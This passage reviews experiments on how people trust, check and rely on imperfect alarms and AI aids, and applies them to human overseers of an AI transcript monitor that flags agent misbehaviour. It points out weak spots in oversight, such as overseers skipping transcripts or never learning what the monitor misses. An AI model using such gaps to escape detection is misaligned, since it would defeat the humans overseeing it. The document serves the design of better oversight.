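In another experiment with 60 people, almost doubling the time for a check, to about 14 seconds, made little difference. Participants checked somewhat fewer alerts and green lights, but only three ignored more than 80% of their alerts.

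A heavier workload changed behavior much more. When another 60 people had a third task, replacing coolant, those with the worst alerts ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 in that group ignored over 90%. People whose alerts were right 70% of the time now mostly followed them without checking. They also relied more on the absence of an alert. When 7% of green lights hid a problem, they checked only about 9% of all green lights.

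This suggests that overseers with access to transcripts will not necessarily read them. Someone whose only job is to review alerts resembles the participants with the lighter workload. A programmer who approves an agent's commands while working on something else is closer to the participants with three tasks. Anthropic's account of careless approvals is consistent with that comparison.

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) meta-analyzed earlier experiments and likewise found that people followed alerts more when alerts were more likely to be right, and relied more on silence when silence was more likely to be right. They cross-checked more when the automation performed worse. Checking seemed to increase more steeply with errors in silence than with errors in alerts, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

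### When checking costs almost nothing

In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, a Naval Research Laboratory study, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014) tested whether people notice what kind of errors an alarm makes. Sixty students steered a drill that earned three units of minerals a second. They could earn another 100 units by sending off a cart when it was full, but the cart was in a hidden window. A tone signaled, not always correctly, that the cart was full.

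The four versions of the alarm had almost the same sensitivity (d′ of about 2.3) but different thresholds. Their hit rates were 91%, 85%, 75% and 67%, with false-alarm rates of 15%, 10%, 5% and 3% respectively. Students who responded to accuracy might have ignored more tones when more of them were false, or looked at the cart more often without a tone when the alarm missed more.

They did neither to a detectable degree. Every group answered at least 94% of the tones on average, so how often they checked the cart after a tone depended on how many tones sounded. They also looked at the cart unprompted about as often with the alarm that missed 33% of full carts as with the one that missed 9%.

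Answering every tone was sensible, because switching windows lost participants only a few units of minerals and the tones were right more often than not. Their behavior therefore does not show that people are unable to judge an alarm. Zuniga and colleagues make the same point. Their computer model, which learned only from the rewards for full carts and stored no memory of the alarm's record, reproduced the pattern well.

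The lack of response to misses is more worrying. Students saw the true state whenever they switched windows, so they could recognise a false alarm at once, but they were not told when a cart had filled and left without a tone. Individuals differed widely, however, and with about 15 people in each group the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate change in unprompted checks.

### Finding out what an alarm has missed

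*Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) studied alarms that missed faults but never raised a false alert. In the experiment, 65 students flew a simulated aircraft for three ten-minute blocks. They kept a drifting cursor on target, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges, which showed 16 faults in each block. One group had no alarm, and the other four had alarms that detected 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 faults.

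The students knew the alarm was imperfect but not how imperfect. If a fault was not dealt with within ten seconds, the gauge reset itself with no other consequence, so students never learned of the faults they overlooked. Their situation was therefore closer to that of an operator without feedback than the situation in the chemical plant, where practice had revealed every miss.

The table's results for detected faults reflect the combined performance of the alarm and the student. The last column is calculated from the other results, on the assumption that every fault with an alert counted as detected.

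| Faults the alarm detected | Students' average estimate | Faults detected by alarm or student | Share of the alarm's misses that students caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 67% | 91% | 70% |
| 75% | 72% | 92% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 80% | 93% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 87% | 96% | 33% |
| No alarm | Not asked | 73% | Not applicable |

Students with the two worse alarms judged them about correctly, and those with the two better ones underrated them. This is surprising, because overlooked misses should make an alarm look better than it is. Students who counted only the misses they caught would have estimated about 76%, 81%, 94% and 98% for the four alarms. Perhaps the students allowed for faults they had not seen, or the misses they caught made a strong impression, or the warning that the alarm was imperfect made them cautious. The experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right.

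Where the students looked matched these beliefs. Those with the two best alarms looked at the gauges relatively little. Those with the worst alarm looked at them more and more over the session, much like the group with no alarm, and the difference appeared only when there was no alert. The worst-alarm group's cursor control also got slightly worse, while that of the other groups improved. So misses mainly changed how much people relied on the alarm's silence, as expected when every alert was true.

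Students with better alarms caught a smaller share of the faults their alarms missed. The evidence for the best alarm is thin, since it missed only three faults per student in the whole session. But the pattern makes sense, because watching the gauges is less useful when the alarm seldom misses anything. It also means that the students with the best alarm had the least evidence about its remaining misses. Every group with an alarm still detected more faults overall than the group without one, including the group whose alarm missed almost a third of them.

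That last result should be interpreted cautiously, because other research has found that a poor alarm can be worse than none. According to Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may keep depending on an alarm that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. Onnasch and colleagues had expected harm below about 70% reliability, but the only harm they found was that the worst alarm required extra attention.

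The students could learn about misses on their own because the gauges were always in view and a fault was recognisable at a glance. An overseer who opens only the alerts cannot spot misses this way. Onnasch and colleagues note that real misses often have consequences, such as an engine overheating, but that these may come late.

When operators can't tell how often an alarm misses something, they may judge its silence by how reliable its alerts seem. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) found in *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* that false alarms affected both compliance with alerts and reliance on silence, but misses did not affect compliance. Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms affected reliance on silence, but their participants already knew how often the alarm missed something.

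False alerts could mislead an overseer who doesn't know this. Raising the transcript monitor's threshold, as in the earlier example, leaves fewer false alerts but more missed cases. An overseer who saw only the alerts would have good reason to think the monitor had improved, and might then trust its silence more even though it was missing more cases.

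## Experiments that tell operators after each decision whether they were right

In a simulated quality check, researchers in Berlin and Tel Aviv compared people who received outcome feedback with people who did not, which none of the alarm experiments described so far did. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University looked at pictures of vertical bars. Each picture stood for a product, and the students decided from the length of the bars whether to reject it. Half the products were faulty, and some good ones looked like faulty ones, so nobody could be right every time.

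One second after each picture appeared, an alarm system showed either a red bar reading "Sort out" or a green one reading "Pass". Half of the students worked with a system that was right 90% of the time (d′ of 2.6), and the other half with one that was right 70% of the time (d′ of 1.05). The students' d′ without a system was about 1.79. Half of each group were told after each of 200 decisions whether they had been right, and the other half were not. Points for right decisions improved the students' odds in a lottery.

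The percentages in the table follow from d′ if both kinds of mistake are equally common.

| Who decided | d′ | Approximate share right |
|---|---|---|
| Better system alone | 2.60 | 90% |
| Students with better system and feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Students with better system, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Students with worse system and feedback | 1.61 | 79% |
| Students with worse system, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |
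| Worse system alone | 1.05 | 70% |

With the better system, students who got feedback made about ten more correct decisions out of 200 than those who didn't (p = 0.009 for the difference in d′). Students who used the system without feedback did not do significantly better than students working without the system. Even the students with feedback would have scored slightly higher if they had copied the system every time.

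With the worse system, feedback made no difference. Both groups did worse than they had alone, though tiredness could explain some of the decline, since the students always worked alone first and for only 60 decisions.

All 80 students had received feedback during practice, on 60 decisions they made alone and another 80 they made with their system. The experiment therefore tests what happens when feedback stops, and provides little evidence about operators who never had any. By the end of practice, the students already trusted the better system more than the worse one (3.35 against 2.53 on a five-point scale). Eighty known outcomes are enough to estimate the accuracy of a 90% accurate system with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The students who then lost feedback still used the system too little, even though they had a fair idea of how good it was.

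### Why feedback did not help with the worse system

The researchers were a little too strict in thinking that students should have ignored the worse system because it was less accurate than they were. If the system's mistakes were independent of the students' own, the best policy was to require slightly less evidence of a fault after a red bar and slightly more after a green one. On that assumption, an ideal user would have been right 84% of the time with the worse system and 92% with the better one.

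*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their threshold in this way, but by too little. This could explain why students gained so little from the better system, but not why they lost accuracy with the worse one, because even a small shift in the right direction should have made them more accurate than working alone.

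Both results also fit a cruder strategy, in which a student copies the system on some randomly chosen cases and decides alone on the others. The two groups without feedback scored 84% and 79%. A student would score 84% by copying the better system on just under a third of cases, and 79% by copying the worse one on about a quarter. To reach the 89% scored by the group with feedback, a student would have to copy the better system on about nine in ten cases. Other strategies could produce the same scores.

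A lack of evidence probably doesn't explain why feedback failed with the worse system. A student working alone would have disagreed with the better system on about 50 of the 200 cases, and the system would have been right on two-thirds of them. The student would have disagreed with the worse system on about 75 cases and been right on nearly two-thirds of them. A student who kept track of who was right could have learned who was better about equally well in either group.

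But the students did not have to commit to an answer before the system gave its advice, so someone who followed a wrong red bar learned that the decision was wrong but not whether they would have got it right alone. This may be why feedback revealed a system's strengths more than its weaknesses, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

Feedback also made students follow both red and green bars more, as measured by how far each colour moved a student's threshold from where it had been without a system. This effect did not differ significantly between the two systems, so feedback may have encouraged students to follow advice in general rather than taught them which system to follow.

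Trust ratings after the main task depended on which system students had used. Feedback had no significant effect on them, so the results do not support the researchers' claim in the abstract that feedback also increased trust. Feedback did raise students' confidence in their decisions, from 3.2 to 4.0 with the better system and from 3.0 to 3.3 with the worse one. Since students made those decisions with a system, the confidence ratings may reflect confidence in the system as well as in themselves.

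The experiment also fits poorly with Lee and Moray's idea that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. Students trusted the worse system less than they had trusted their own decisions, but still followed some of its advice. Across all 80 students, those who trusted their system more after practice later relied more on green bars (r = 0.31), but this correlation may only reflect the difference between the two systems.

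The researchers suspect that students saw the task as teamwork. People may feel obliged to use a helper they have been given and to contribute to a task they are in charge of. The researchers compare this with an experiment by the psychologists Harvey and Fischer, in which experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice. If this explanation is right, telling people how often they are wrong will not be enough, because they also need to know which decisions are theirs to make.

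### When seeing mistakes drives people away from a good aid

Operators who learn the outcome of each decision repeatedly see an imperfect monitor's mistakes. In three studies with students, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (*The role of trust in automation reliance*, 2003) found that people initially considered an automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation also increased reliance when the aid did not deserve it. An operator who knows that a monitor raises false alarms on file deletions may therefore forgive those alarms, whether or not the monitor is good overall.

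In a 1986 experiment, people departed more from a helpful rule when they received feedback. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Arkes and colleagues asked participants to judge from three grades whether students had made the honours roll. Participants had a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and one group was also warned that people who tried to beat it usually did much worse. Most departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than they would have by following it.

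The aids differed in accuracy, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one with the better alarm system. Someone who follows a 70% accurate rule learns of a mistake in three cases out of ten, and each mistake is a reason to look for a better rule. A 90% accurate system makes a third as many mistakes. Participants in the honours-roll task may also have felt that they knew something about grades, whereas those judging the lengths of bars were unlikely to have prior opinions.

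Liang and colleagues studied what would make people use an aid when it helps and ignore it when it doesn't. Psychology students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. They were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and barely more than half the time on hard ones. The aid, an algorithm, was right 70% of the time on both, and the students knew this. Their best strategy was to use it on every hard display and ignore it on the easy ones.

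In the second of the three experiments, 162 participants could request the algorithm's answer but had to wait one second for it. Everyone practised on easy displays with feedback after each one, and some practised on hard ones as well. During the main task, half saw a summary of their accuracy on easy and hard displays after every 80 displays. Because this feedback was aggregate, the experiment doesn't show how feedback after each display would have affected participants during the main task.

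Practice on hard displays helped. Participants who had practised on them requested the algorithm on 40% of hard displays, compared with 30% for those who had practised only on easy ones. Both groups chose not to request it on more than 90% of easy displays. The summaries had no overall effect, but among participants who had practised only on easy displays, they reduced requests from 24% to 15% of all displays. Liang and colleagues suggest that these participants used the summaries to track their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

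In the third experiment, all 65 participants practised on hard displays, and every summary listed the algorithm's accuracy alongside their own. Half also received a hint that they could get 70% of the hard displays right by using the algorithm for them. Those given the hint requested the algorithm on 56% of hard displays and the others on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. They got 65% of the hard displays right, and the others got 63%.

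Participants understood where the algorithm was useful but used it there less often than they should have. Some may have wanted to improve at the task, which is reasonable in an experiment and sometimes in a job. They also requested the algorithm on some easy displays, where they hardly needed it. Liang and colleagues think they may have been checking it on cases where they knew the answer. Operators can check a monitor the same way on transcripts that are easy to judge, but they will learn little about its performance on difficult ones unless it is equally accurate on both, as this algorithm was.

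### How results can distort trust

Operators who receive feedback learn both how a decision turned out and whether the monitor was right, and the two can be hard to separate. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) tracked the trust of 75 people over 40 decisions each. Participants first looked at 150 pictures. Later they saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they remembered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and chose again. After learning whether their final choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

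The table shows the average change in trust after each combination of events. It leaves out two combinations that almost never occurred, in which people rejected a recommendation that agreed with their first choice.

| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
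| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by how good it was at the time. Here, the aid lost 5.0 points after wrong advice if the participant gave up a right answer because of it, but 3.7 if the participant ignored it (p = 0.01), even though the aid had made the same mistake. After right advice, the final result made no detectable difference.

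Yang and colleagues also found a contrast effect, in which people judged the aid by comparison with their own performance. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points if the participant's first choice had been wrong, compared with 1.2 points if it had been right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more if the first choice had been right, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

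Part of the outcome bias could simply reflect how much people trusted the aid beforehand. People probably follow wrong advice more often when they trust the aid, and even a perfectly rational person who expected the aid to be right would revise that expectation more after a failure than someone who already had doubts.

Trust also fell about two to three times as much after a failure as it rose after a success. Failures do have a stronger effect, as Yang and colleagues note, but this need not be a bias. If a person expects the aid to be right 75% of the time, a success is 25 points better than expected and a failure is 75 points worse, so a rational person would also react three times as strongly to the failure. At 80%, the ratio would be four to one.

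People learned which aids were better despite these distortions. After the last decision, average trust was 57 for the 70% accurate aid, 74 for the 80% accurate one and 82 for the 90% accurate one. Over the 40 cases, trust depended most on how often the aid had failed.

The consequences of a monitor's misses could affect trust more where failures are rare. An overseer may learn of only two misses in a year, one that destroyed data and one that somebody caught in time. Both are equally good evidence of what the monitor fails to detect, but the overseer would probably lose more trust over the one that destroyed data.

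### Changing a belief and changing what one does

Feedback may not change a person's opinion of the monitor, or it may change their opinion but not their behaviour. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured both opinion and behaviour. They recruited 240 people online, each of whom did ten tasks of each kind, in varying order: finding grammatical errors, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. For each task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI answer, then saw the right answer and the AI's answer. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers had fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for trips and 90% for pictures.

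To judge how much people ought to change their minds, the researchers used a standard rule from probability theory:

new belief = (S × starting belief + right answers) / (S + all answers seen).

Here S is the weight of the starting belief, measured in imaginary earlier cases. If someone begins at 70% with an S of 10 and the AI gets its first answer wrong, the new belief should be 7/11, or 64%. Where possible, the researchers worked out S from what participants said they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, so the benchmark could reflect differences in how open-minded they were at the start.

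People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the rule required. In the example, they would have moved to 67%. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with a belief 10 points higher began the next one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this carryover as a mistake because the accuracies on different tasks were unrelated. With a real AI system, it could be sensible, since a model that does well on one task may be more likely to do well on another. But an operator who sees a monitor catch obvious sabotage could expect too much of it on subtle deception.

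An average of one half could mean that everyone changes their mind by half as much as they should, or that people often report no change at all. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the same data and found that 67% of reports did not change after feedback. The reports that did change moved, on average, by 95% of what the rule required.

The second figure is pushed up by counting only the reports that moved, which leaves out the weakest responses, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. People may also leave a report unchanged when their belief has shifted slightly. Someone at 70% with an S of 10 who has seen five answers should rise by only about 2 points after another right one, and may not bother to move the slider. Still, some people clearly learned less. Those who never moved their reports were off by about 30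 points on average at both the start and the end of a task, while the others' average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

When people's belief in the AI was 10 points higher and their self-confidence was unchanged, the odds that they let it answer were about 21% higher. When their self-confidence was 10 points higher, the odds were about 14% lower. Biswas and colleagues call belief in the AI the main influence, but the two effects are fairly close in size. So better feedback about a monitor may change little for an operator who is overconfident in their own judgement.

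In the alarm experiment, by contrast, feedback changed how much students followed the system without detectably changing how much they said they trusted it. The feedback may have kept reminding them what they stood to lose by not following the system, so that they acted on an opinion they already held. A single five-point rating could also have missed a small change in trust.

### Which mistakes feedback corrected

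Outcome feedback helped most when people underused an aid that was clearly better than they were. It could also help them resist a very bad aid, as it did in Jones and colleagues' experiment when the adviser had always been wrong.

Feedback after each decision did not stop people from giving too much weight to the 70% accurate alarm system. People soon notice when an adviser is always wrong, but following one that is right 70% of the time mostly leads to correct decisions. Users then have to notice that they would have done better alone, which feedback on the final decision does not show them. Operators could make that comparison if they recorded their own verdict before seeing the monitor's, although Arkes and colleagues' results suggest that some would then overrate their chances of beating a good monitor.

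These experiments also gave participants many problems to learn from. Half the products in the quality check were faulty, so students with feedback saw about 100 faults in 200 decisions. An overseer who learned the truth about 200 randomly chosen transcripts from the earlier example would have only about a one in five chance of seeing any misbehaviour. Even complete feedback on ordinary cases would therefore teach the overseer almost nothing about misses for a long time, which is one reason to add test cases with known answers.

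## Experiments that state a monitor's reliability or grade its alerts

A developer who has measured a monitor's reliability can tell operators the results, so they don't have to infer it from outcomes. The developer can state the results as percentages, or use them to mark each alert as more or less likely to be right. Most experiments on these designs also gave participants some feedback, during practice or the task, so they only partly show how well the designs work without feedback.

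### Which figures people can use

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of describing the same detector to the people using it. The 60 participants steered simulated drones by keeping a drifting circle on a crosshair, and reported any person who appeared in the drones' photographs. They could look at only one task at a time. A detector announced "Danger" when it found a person and otherwise stayed silent. Each participant did 50 ten-second rounds with a better detector and 50 with a worse one, and a person appeared in 30% of the rounds.

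One group saw the detector's overall accuracy. Another saw its predictive values, meaning the share of alerts and the share of silences that were right. The third group saw its hit rate and correct-rejection rate, which is the share of harmless rounds that raise no alert (100% minus the false-alarm rate). The figures stayed on the screen throughout. The last two columns of the table show how often people accepted a silence without looking at the photographs.

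| Figures on screen | Worse detector | Better detector | Silences accepted, worse detector | Silences accepted, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% | 47% | 80% |
| Predictive values (alerts, silences) | 54%, 92% | 78%, 97% | 84% | 91% |
| Hit rate, correct-rejection rate | 87%, 69% | 93%, 89% | 38% | 60% |

Participants who saw predictive values relied on the monitor's silence more than the other groups did. Those who saw hit and correct-rejection rates earned fewer points than either of the other groups because they steered less well. The kind of figure shown had no detectable effect on trust, compliance with alerts or the number of threats found.

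Du and colleagues consider a reliance rate appropriate if it matches the share of silences that are correct. This is probability matching, which is no better a policy for silences than for alerts. But their result also holds under a better benchmark. Only 2 of the worse detector's 26 silences were wrong, and finding a threat earned at most five points, so checking the photographs after a silence gained at most 0.4 points on average. Unless checking lost them even fewer points in steering, people should have accepted every silence. The group given predictive values came closest to doing so.

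Checking an alert from the worse detector could gain a participant up to 2.3 points, because 11 of its 24 alerts were false. Participants in every group checked many of the alerts. Du and colleagues regard this as excessive, but it may have been sensible with the worse detector.

The difference in points is harder to interpret. With the worse detector, the group that saw hit rates finished about 35 points behind the group that saw overall accuracy. It looked for itself only about two more times when the detector was silent, which could have lost it at most 20 steering points. Some of the gap probably had another cause, such as longer looks or differences in skill.

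### From a hit rate to the chance that an alert is right

An operator who hears an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right, and a hit rate does not answer that question without two more numbers. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then

positive predictive value = hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

The worse detector had a hit rate of 0.87 and a false alarm rate of 0.31, and the base rate was 0.3. True alerts occurred in 26% of rounds and false alerts in 22%, so 54% of alerts were correct. Du and colleagues did not tell participants the base rate, so those who saw the hit rate had to estimate it to calculate this percentage. The experiment can't show whether they could have calculated it if given all three numbers.

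Many people would probably still have struggled, because a hit rate is easy to mistake for the chance that an alert is right. Research that Du and colleagues cite suggests that people reason better with counts, such as "13 of 24 alerts were right", than with percentages.

Predictive values are easier to use, but they become inaccurate when the base rate changes. The next table shows how the predictive values of the better detector from the experiment change when only the frequency of threats changes.

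| Base rate | Hit rate | Correct-rejection rate | Overall accuracy | Alerts that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 89% | 90% | 78% | 97% |
| 5% | 93% | 89% | 89% | 30% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 93% | 89% | 89% | 8% | 99.9% |

If threats became rare but the screen still showed "78%", most alerts would be false, yet the operator would believe most of them. Overall accuracy would hardly change, so it would not help the operator notice the problem.

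Du and colleagues expect predictive values to be even more useful at low base rates, because a detector is then silent most of the time. This is doubtful for an overseer who wants to know whether a monitor misses much. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, the monitor is right about 99.99% of the transcripts it doesn't flag. A monitor that never raises an alert would be right about 99.9% of them. Both figures sound excellent, although the first monitor's hit rate is 90% and the second's is 0%. The predictive value can help an overseer decide what to do about a single unflagged transcript, but deciding whether to keep the monitor also requires its hit rate.

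The experiments that Du and colleagues review mostly favour predictive values too. In one, people used an imperfect identification aid to distinguish friendly soldiers from enemies, and knowing how often its "unknown" signal was right improved their reliance on it. In another, participants were told that an automatic system's hit rate was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", with no apparent benefit. The exception is a sonar task in which rings on the display showed how likely each signal was to be a target, but did not seem to make people better at telling targets from noise.

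### When people understand the figure but don't use it

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested whether people ignore a stated accuracy because they don't understand it. In the main study, 281 online participants each decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some saw only the advice, others also read that the AI was 75% accurate, and a third group read both that figure and an analogy, for example that the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast.

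The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, while participants' final decisions were right only 52% of the time, so on average they would have done much better by copying the AI. Neither the figure nor the analogies had a detectable effect on how often participants followed its advice. People who read an analogy made fewer correct decisions (48%) than those who saw only the advice (54%) or the advice and the figure (55%).

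People who knew the subject of their analogy well found the analogy more useful and felt they understood the AI better, but they did not rely on the AI any differently. He et al. did not test whether these people actually understood the figure better. A further study, in which 248 people each saw several analogies, also found that analogies did not lead to appropriate reliance.

He and colleagues think the likely reason is that participants overestimated their own ability. People have a reason to defer to an AI that is 75% accurate only if they expect to do worse alone. In a pilot study without AI advice, 20 people were right on only 43% of the applications, but participants in the main study had no way of knowing how bad they were at the task.

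Another possibility is that people already expected the AI to be about as accurate as the figure stated. In an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, people who saw no accuracy figure agreed with a model in about 75% of their final decisions. Reading that the model was 60% or 70% accurate made no difference, and reading that it was 90% or 95% accurate raised agreement only to about 80%. If people already assume that an AI is right about three times out of four, telling them so will change little. Disclosing accuracy did affect reliance in Lu and Yin's experiment, but that experiment compared people who read that a model was 50% accurate with people who read that it was 80% accurate.

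### When the stated reliability is wrong

A monitor's stated reliability can be wrong because the developer tested the monitor on unusual cases or because the monitor has changed since. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2015) gave people automation that was 75% reliable. They told some people that it was 90% reliable, others that it was 60% reliable, and a comparison group the true figure. One experiment lasted two days and the other lasted four.

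At first, people expected the automation to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the reliability ratings of people told 90% no longer differed from the true level, but people told 60% still underrated the automation's reliability at the end of both experiments. The wrong figures seemed to have little effect on how people used the automation, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

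Participants recovered from the overstated figure, which suggests that they could see enough of the automation's mistakes to correct for it. Yin and colleagues' participants likewise stopped being influenced by the stated accuracy once they saw how accurate the model had been on their own cases. Operators without feedback can't correct a stated figure this way. An overseer who reads the flagged transcripts will eventually notice if a developer has overstated how often a monitor's alerts are right, but could go on believing an overstated hit rate for years.

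The understated figure had a lasting effect, which is a reason not to quote a deliberately low number to keep operators alert. Doing so may leave them with a poor opinion of the monitor without making them check more.

### Showing people how the AI goes wrong

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) presents a training exercise for situations in which nobody knows how accurate an AI will be, for example because it will be given unfamiliar kinds of data. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind its verdict. They judged ten reviews before the exercise and ten after, and the AI was right about eight in each set.

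In the exercise, 177 participants "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. They decided whether its verdict was right, corrected any highlights that seemed misleading, and then saw the answers. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

The exercise did not improve people's estimates of the AI. Across all groups, participants on average underrated it, estimating both before and after the exercise that it had been right on 5.8 of ten reviews. Their average estimates of their own final answers, 6.6 right out of ten before and 6.4 after, were close to the true average of 6.4.

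Among those who did the debugging exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and the share of disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer fell from 34% to 28%. He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses made people less willing to rely on it, particularly if they saw its worst mistakes first. However, the changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one that did no debugging, so tiredness could also explain the decline.

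Even if the exercise did reduce reliance, participants may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from an unrepresentative sample. The researchers chose the eight reviews so that the AI was wrong on four, more than twice its usual error rate. Such examples can teach an operator what a monitor's mistakes look like, but not how often it makes them. The exercise also needed reviews with known answers and highlights that the researchers had corrected by hand, so it could replace feedback only after someone had done that work.

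### Reporting reliability case by case

A single accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which advice to follow. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (*Beyond Predictions*, 2025) tested how finely an AI should report its own performance. They asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, education and job. One group worked alone, and the other four saw a model's predictions, which were right 80% of the time.

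People working alone were right on 78.0% of cases. Those who saw only the model's predictions were right on 79.0%, and those who also read that the model was 80% accurate were right on 79.6%. Two other groups saw the predictions along with information about each case. People shown the model's confidence in its prediction were right on 82.5% of cases, and people shown how often the model was right about similar people were right on 81.5%. Only these two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and they slightly outperformed the model.

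Seeing the overall figure made people follow the model more, but not more selectively. Compared with seeing only the predictions, it raised the odds of following right advice by about 32% and wrong advice by about 33%, although the second increase was not statistically significant.

People who had information about each case followed wrong advice less often when that information suggested doubt. But Behzad and colleagues had designed the model to show too much confidence on four of its eight mistakes, and in those cases the information made people follow the wrong advice more often. Similarly, an overseer who checks only a monitor's low-confidence verdicts would miss some kinds of misbehaviour if the monitor consistently classified them as harmless with high confidence.

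The participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could judge how reliable the confidence figures were. An operator without feedback would have to accept the figures without evidence unless someone had compared the monitor's stated confidence with how often it was right.

### Graded alerts

A graded alert, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, uses the same idea with fewer levels. It adds a second, stricter threshold to the single one in an ordinary alarm, so cases above both produce an "alarm" and cases between them produce a "warning".

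Grading alerts could make the transcript monitor more useful. Of its 1,089 alerts, about 170 also exceed the stricter threshold described earlier, and 41% of those are right. If the monitor marked those as alarms and the rest as warnings, only about 2% of the warnings would be right. An overseer with time to read only 170 transcripts would find about 70 bad ones by reading the alarms, but only about 14 by choosing from all the alerts at random. The other 20 bad transcripts would still be marked as warnings, whereas raising the threshold would have hidden them.

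Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested graded alerts in their simulated chemical plant. Sixty people worked with either a red-and-green alarm or one that added an amber warning. Both systems raised the same number of alerts. In each block of 100 containers, the graded system gave 16 red alarms, of which 14 were correct. Participants learned their system's reliability from 60 practice cases with a sound after each mistake, then worked through 100 cases without feedback.

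People with graded alerts trusted their system more, followed its red alarms more often, made better decisions about the containers, and completed more chemical orders. Being able to inspect the containers improved decisions with both systems, but inspections reduced the number of orders only for people with ungraded alerts. Wiczorek and Manzey had expected people with graded alerts to save time by acting on red alarms directly and inspecting only after amber warnings.

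Graded alerts have not always helped. Wickens and Colcombe found that they did not improve how people divided their attention in a simulated cockpit, although the grades in that study showed how close another aircraft was, not how likely the alert was to be right. Adding more grades may also help little. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) raised the possibility that people would simplify a four-grade alarm by treating the two upper grades alike and the two lower grades alike.

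*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that how much grading helps depends on the monitor's overall reliability. Students searched X-ray images of bags for weapons and other forbidden items, which were in 30% of the bags. They knew whether their system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and used it both with two messages ("Danger" and "Safe") and with four. The table shows, per 100 bags, how many of the bags with each message contained a forbidden item.

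| Message | System right 70% of the time | System right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 9 of 13 | 24 of 27 |
| Warning | 12 of 29 | 3 of 7 |
| Possible safe | 7 of 35 | 2 of 9 |
| Safe | 2 of 23 | 1 of 57 |

With the 90% accurate system, people did worse with four messages than with two (p = 0.003). Their d′ with four messages was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone. Zhou concludes that graded alerts suit less reliable systems, but the differences at 70% and 80% accuracy were not significant, so the experiment provides little evidence that grading helped there.

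Zhou's explanation, that finer distinctions add little when a system is nearly always right, doesn't fit the table. The 90% accurate system made ten mistakes per 100 bags, six of them among the 16 bags marked "Warning" or "Possible safe". A student who followed the other messages and searched those 16 bags carefully could have corrected most of the mistakes. The extra messages may have confused people, as Zhou also suggests, or the result may be due to chance. Only 18 students took part, six at each level of reliability, and Zhou had excluded one person for scoring below the system, which can distort results in groups this small.

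### What each design corrects and what it needs

Some of these designs can change how much an operator trusts a monitor in general, and others can help the operator choose which verdicts to follow or check. They also differ in how much someone must know about the monitor beforehand.

| Design | What it can correct | What someone must have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | General trust | How often the monitor is right on cases with known answers |
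| Predictive values | Trust in alerts and trust in silence, separately | How often alerts and silences are right at the current base rate |
| Hit and false-alarm rates | Beliefs about how much the monitor misses | Its verdicts on known problems and known harmless cases |
| Confidence or accuracy for each case | The choice of which verdicts to follow | How often the monitor is right at each confidence level or on each type of case |
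| Graded alerts | The choice of which alerts to follow or check first | How often each grade is right |
| Debugging exercise | Knowledge of typical mistakes, though it did not improve reliance | The right answers to a few instructive cases |

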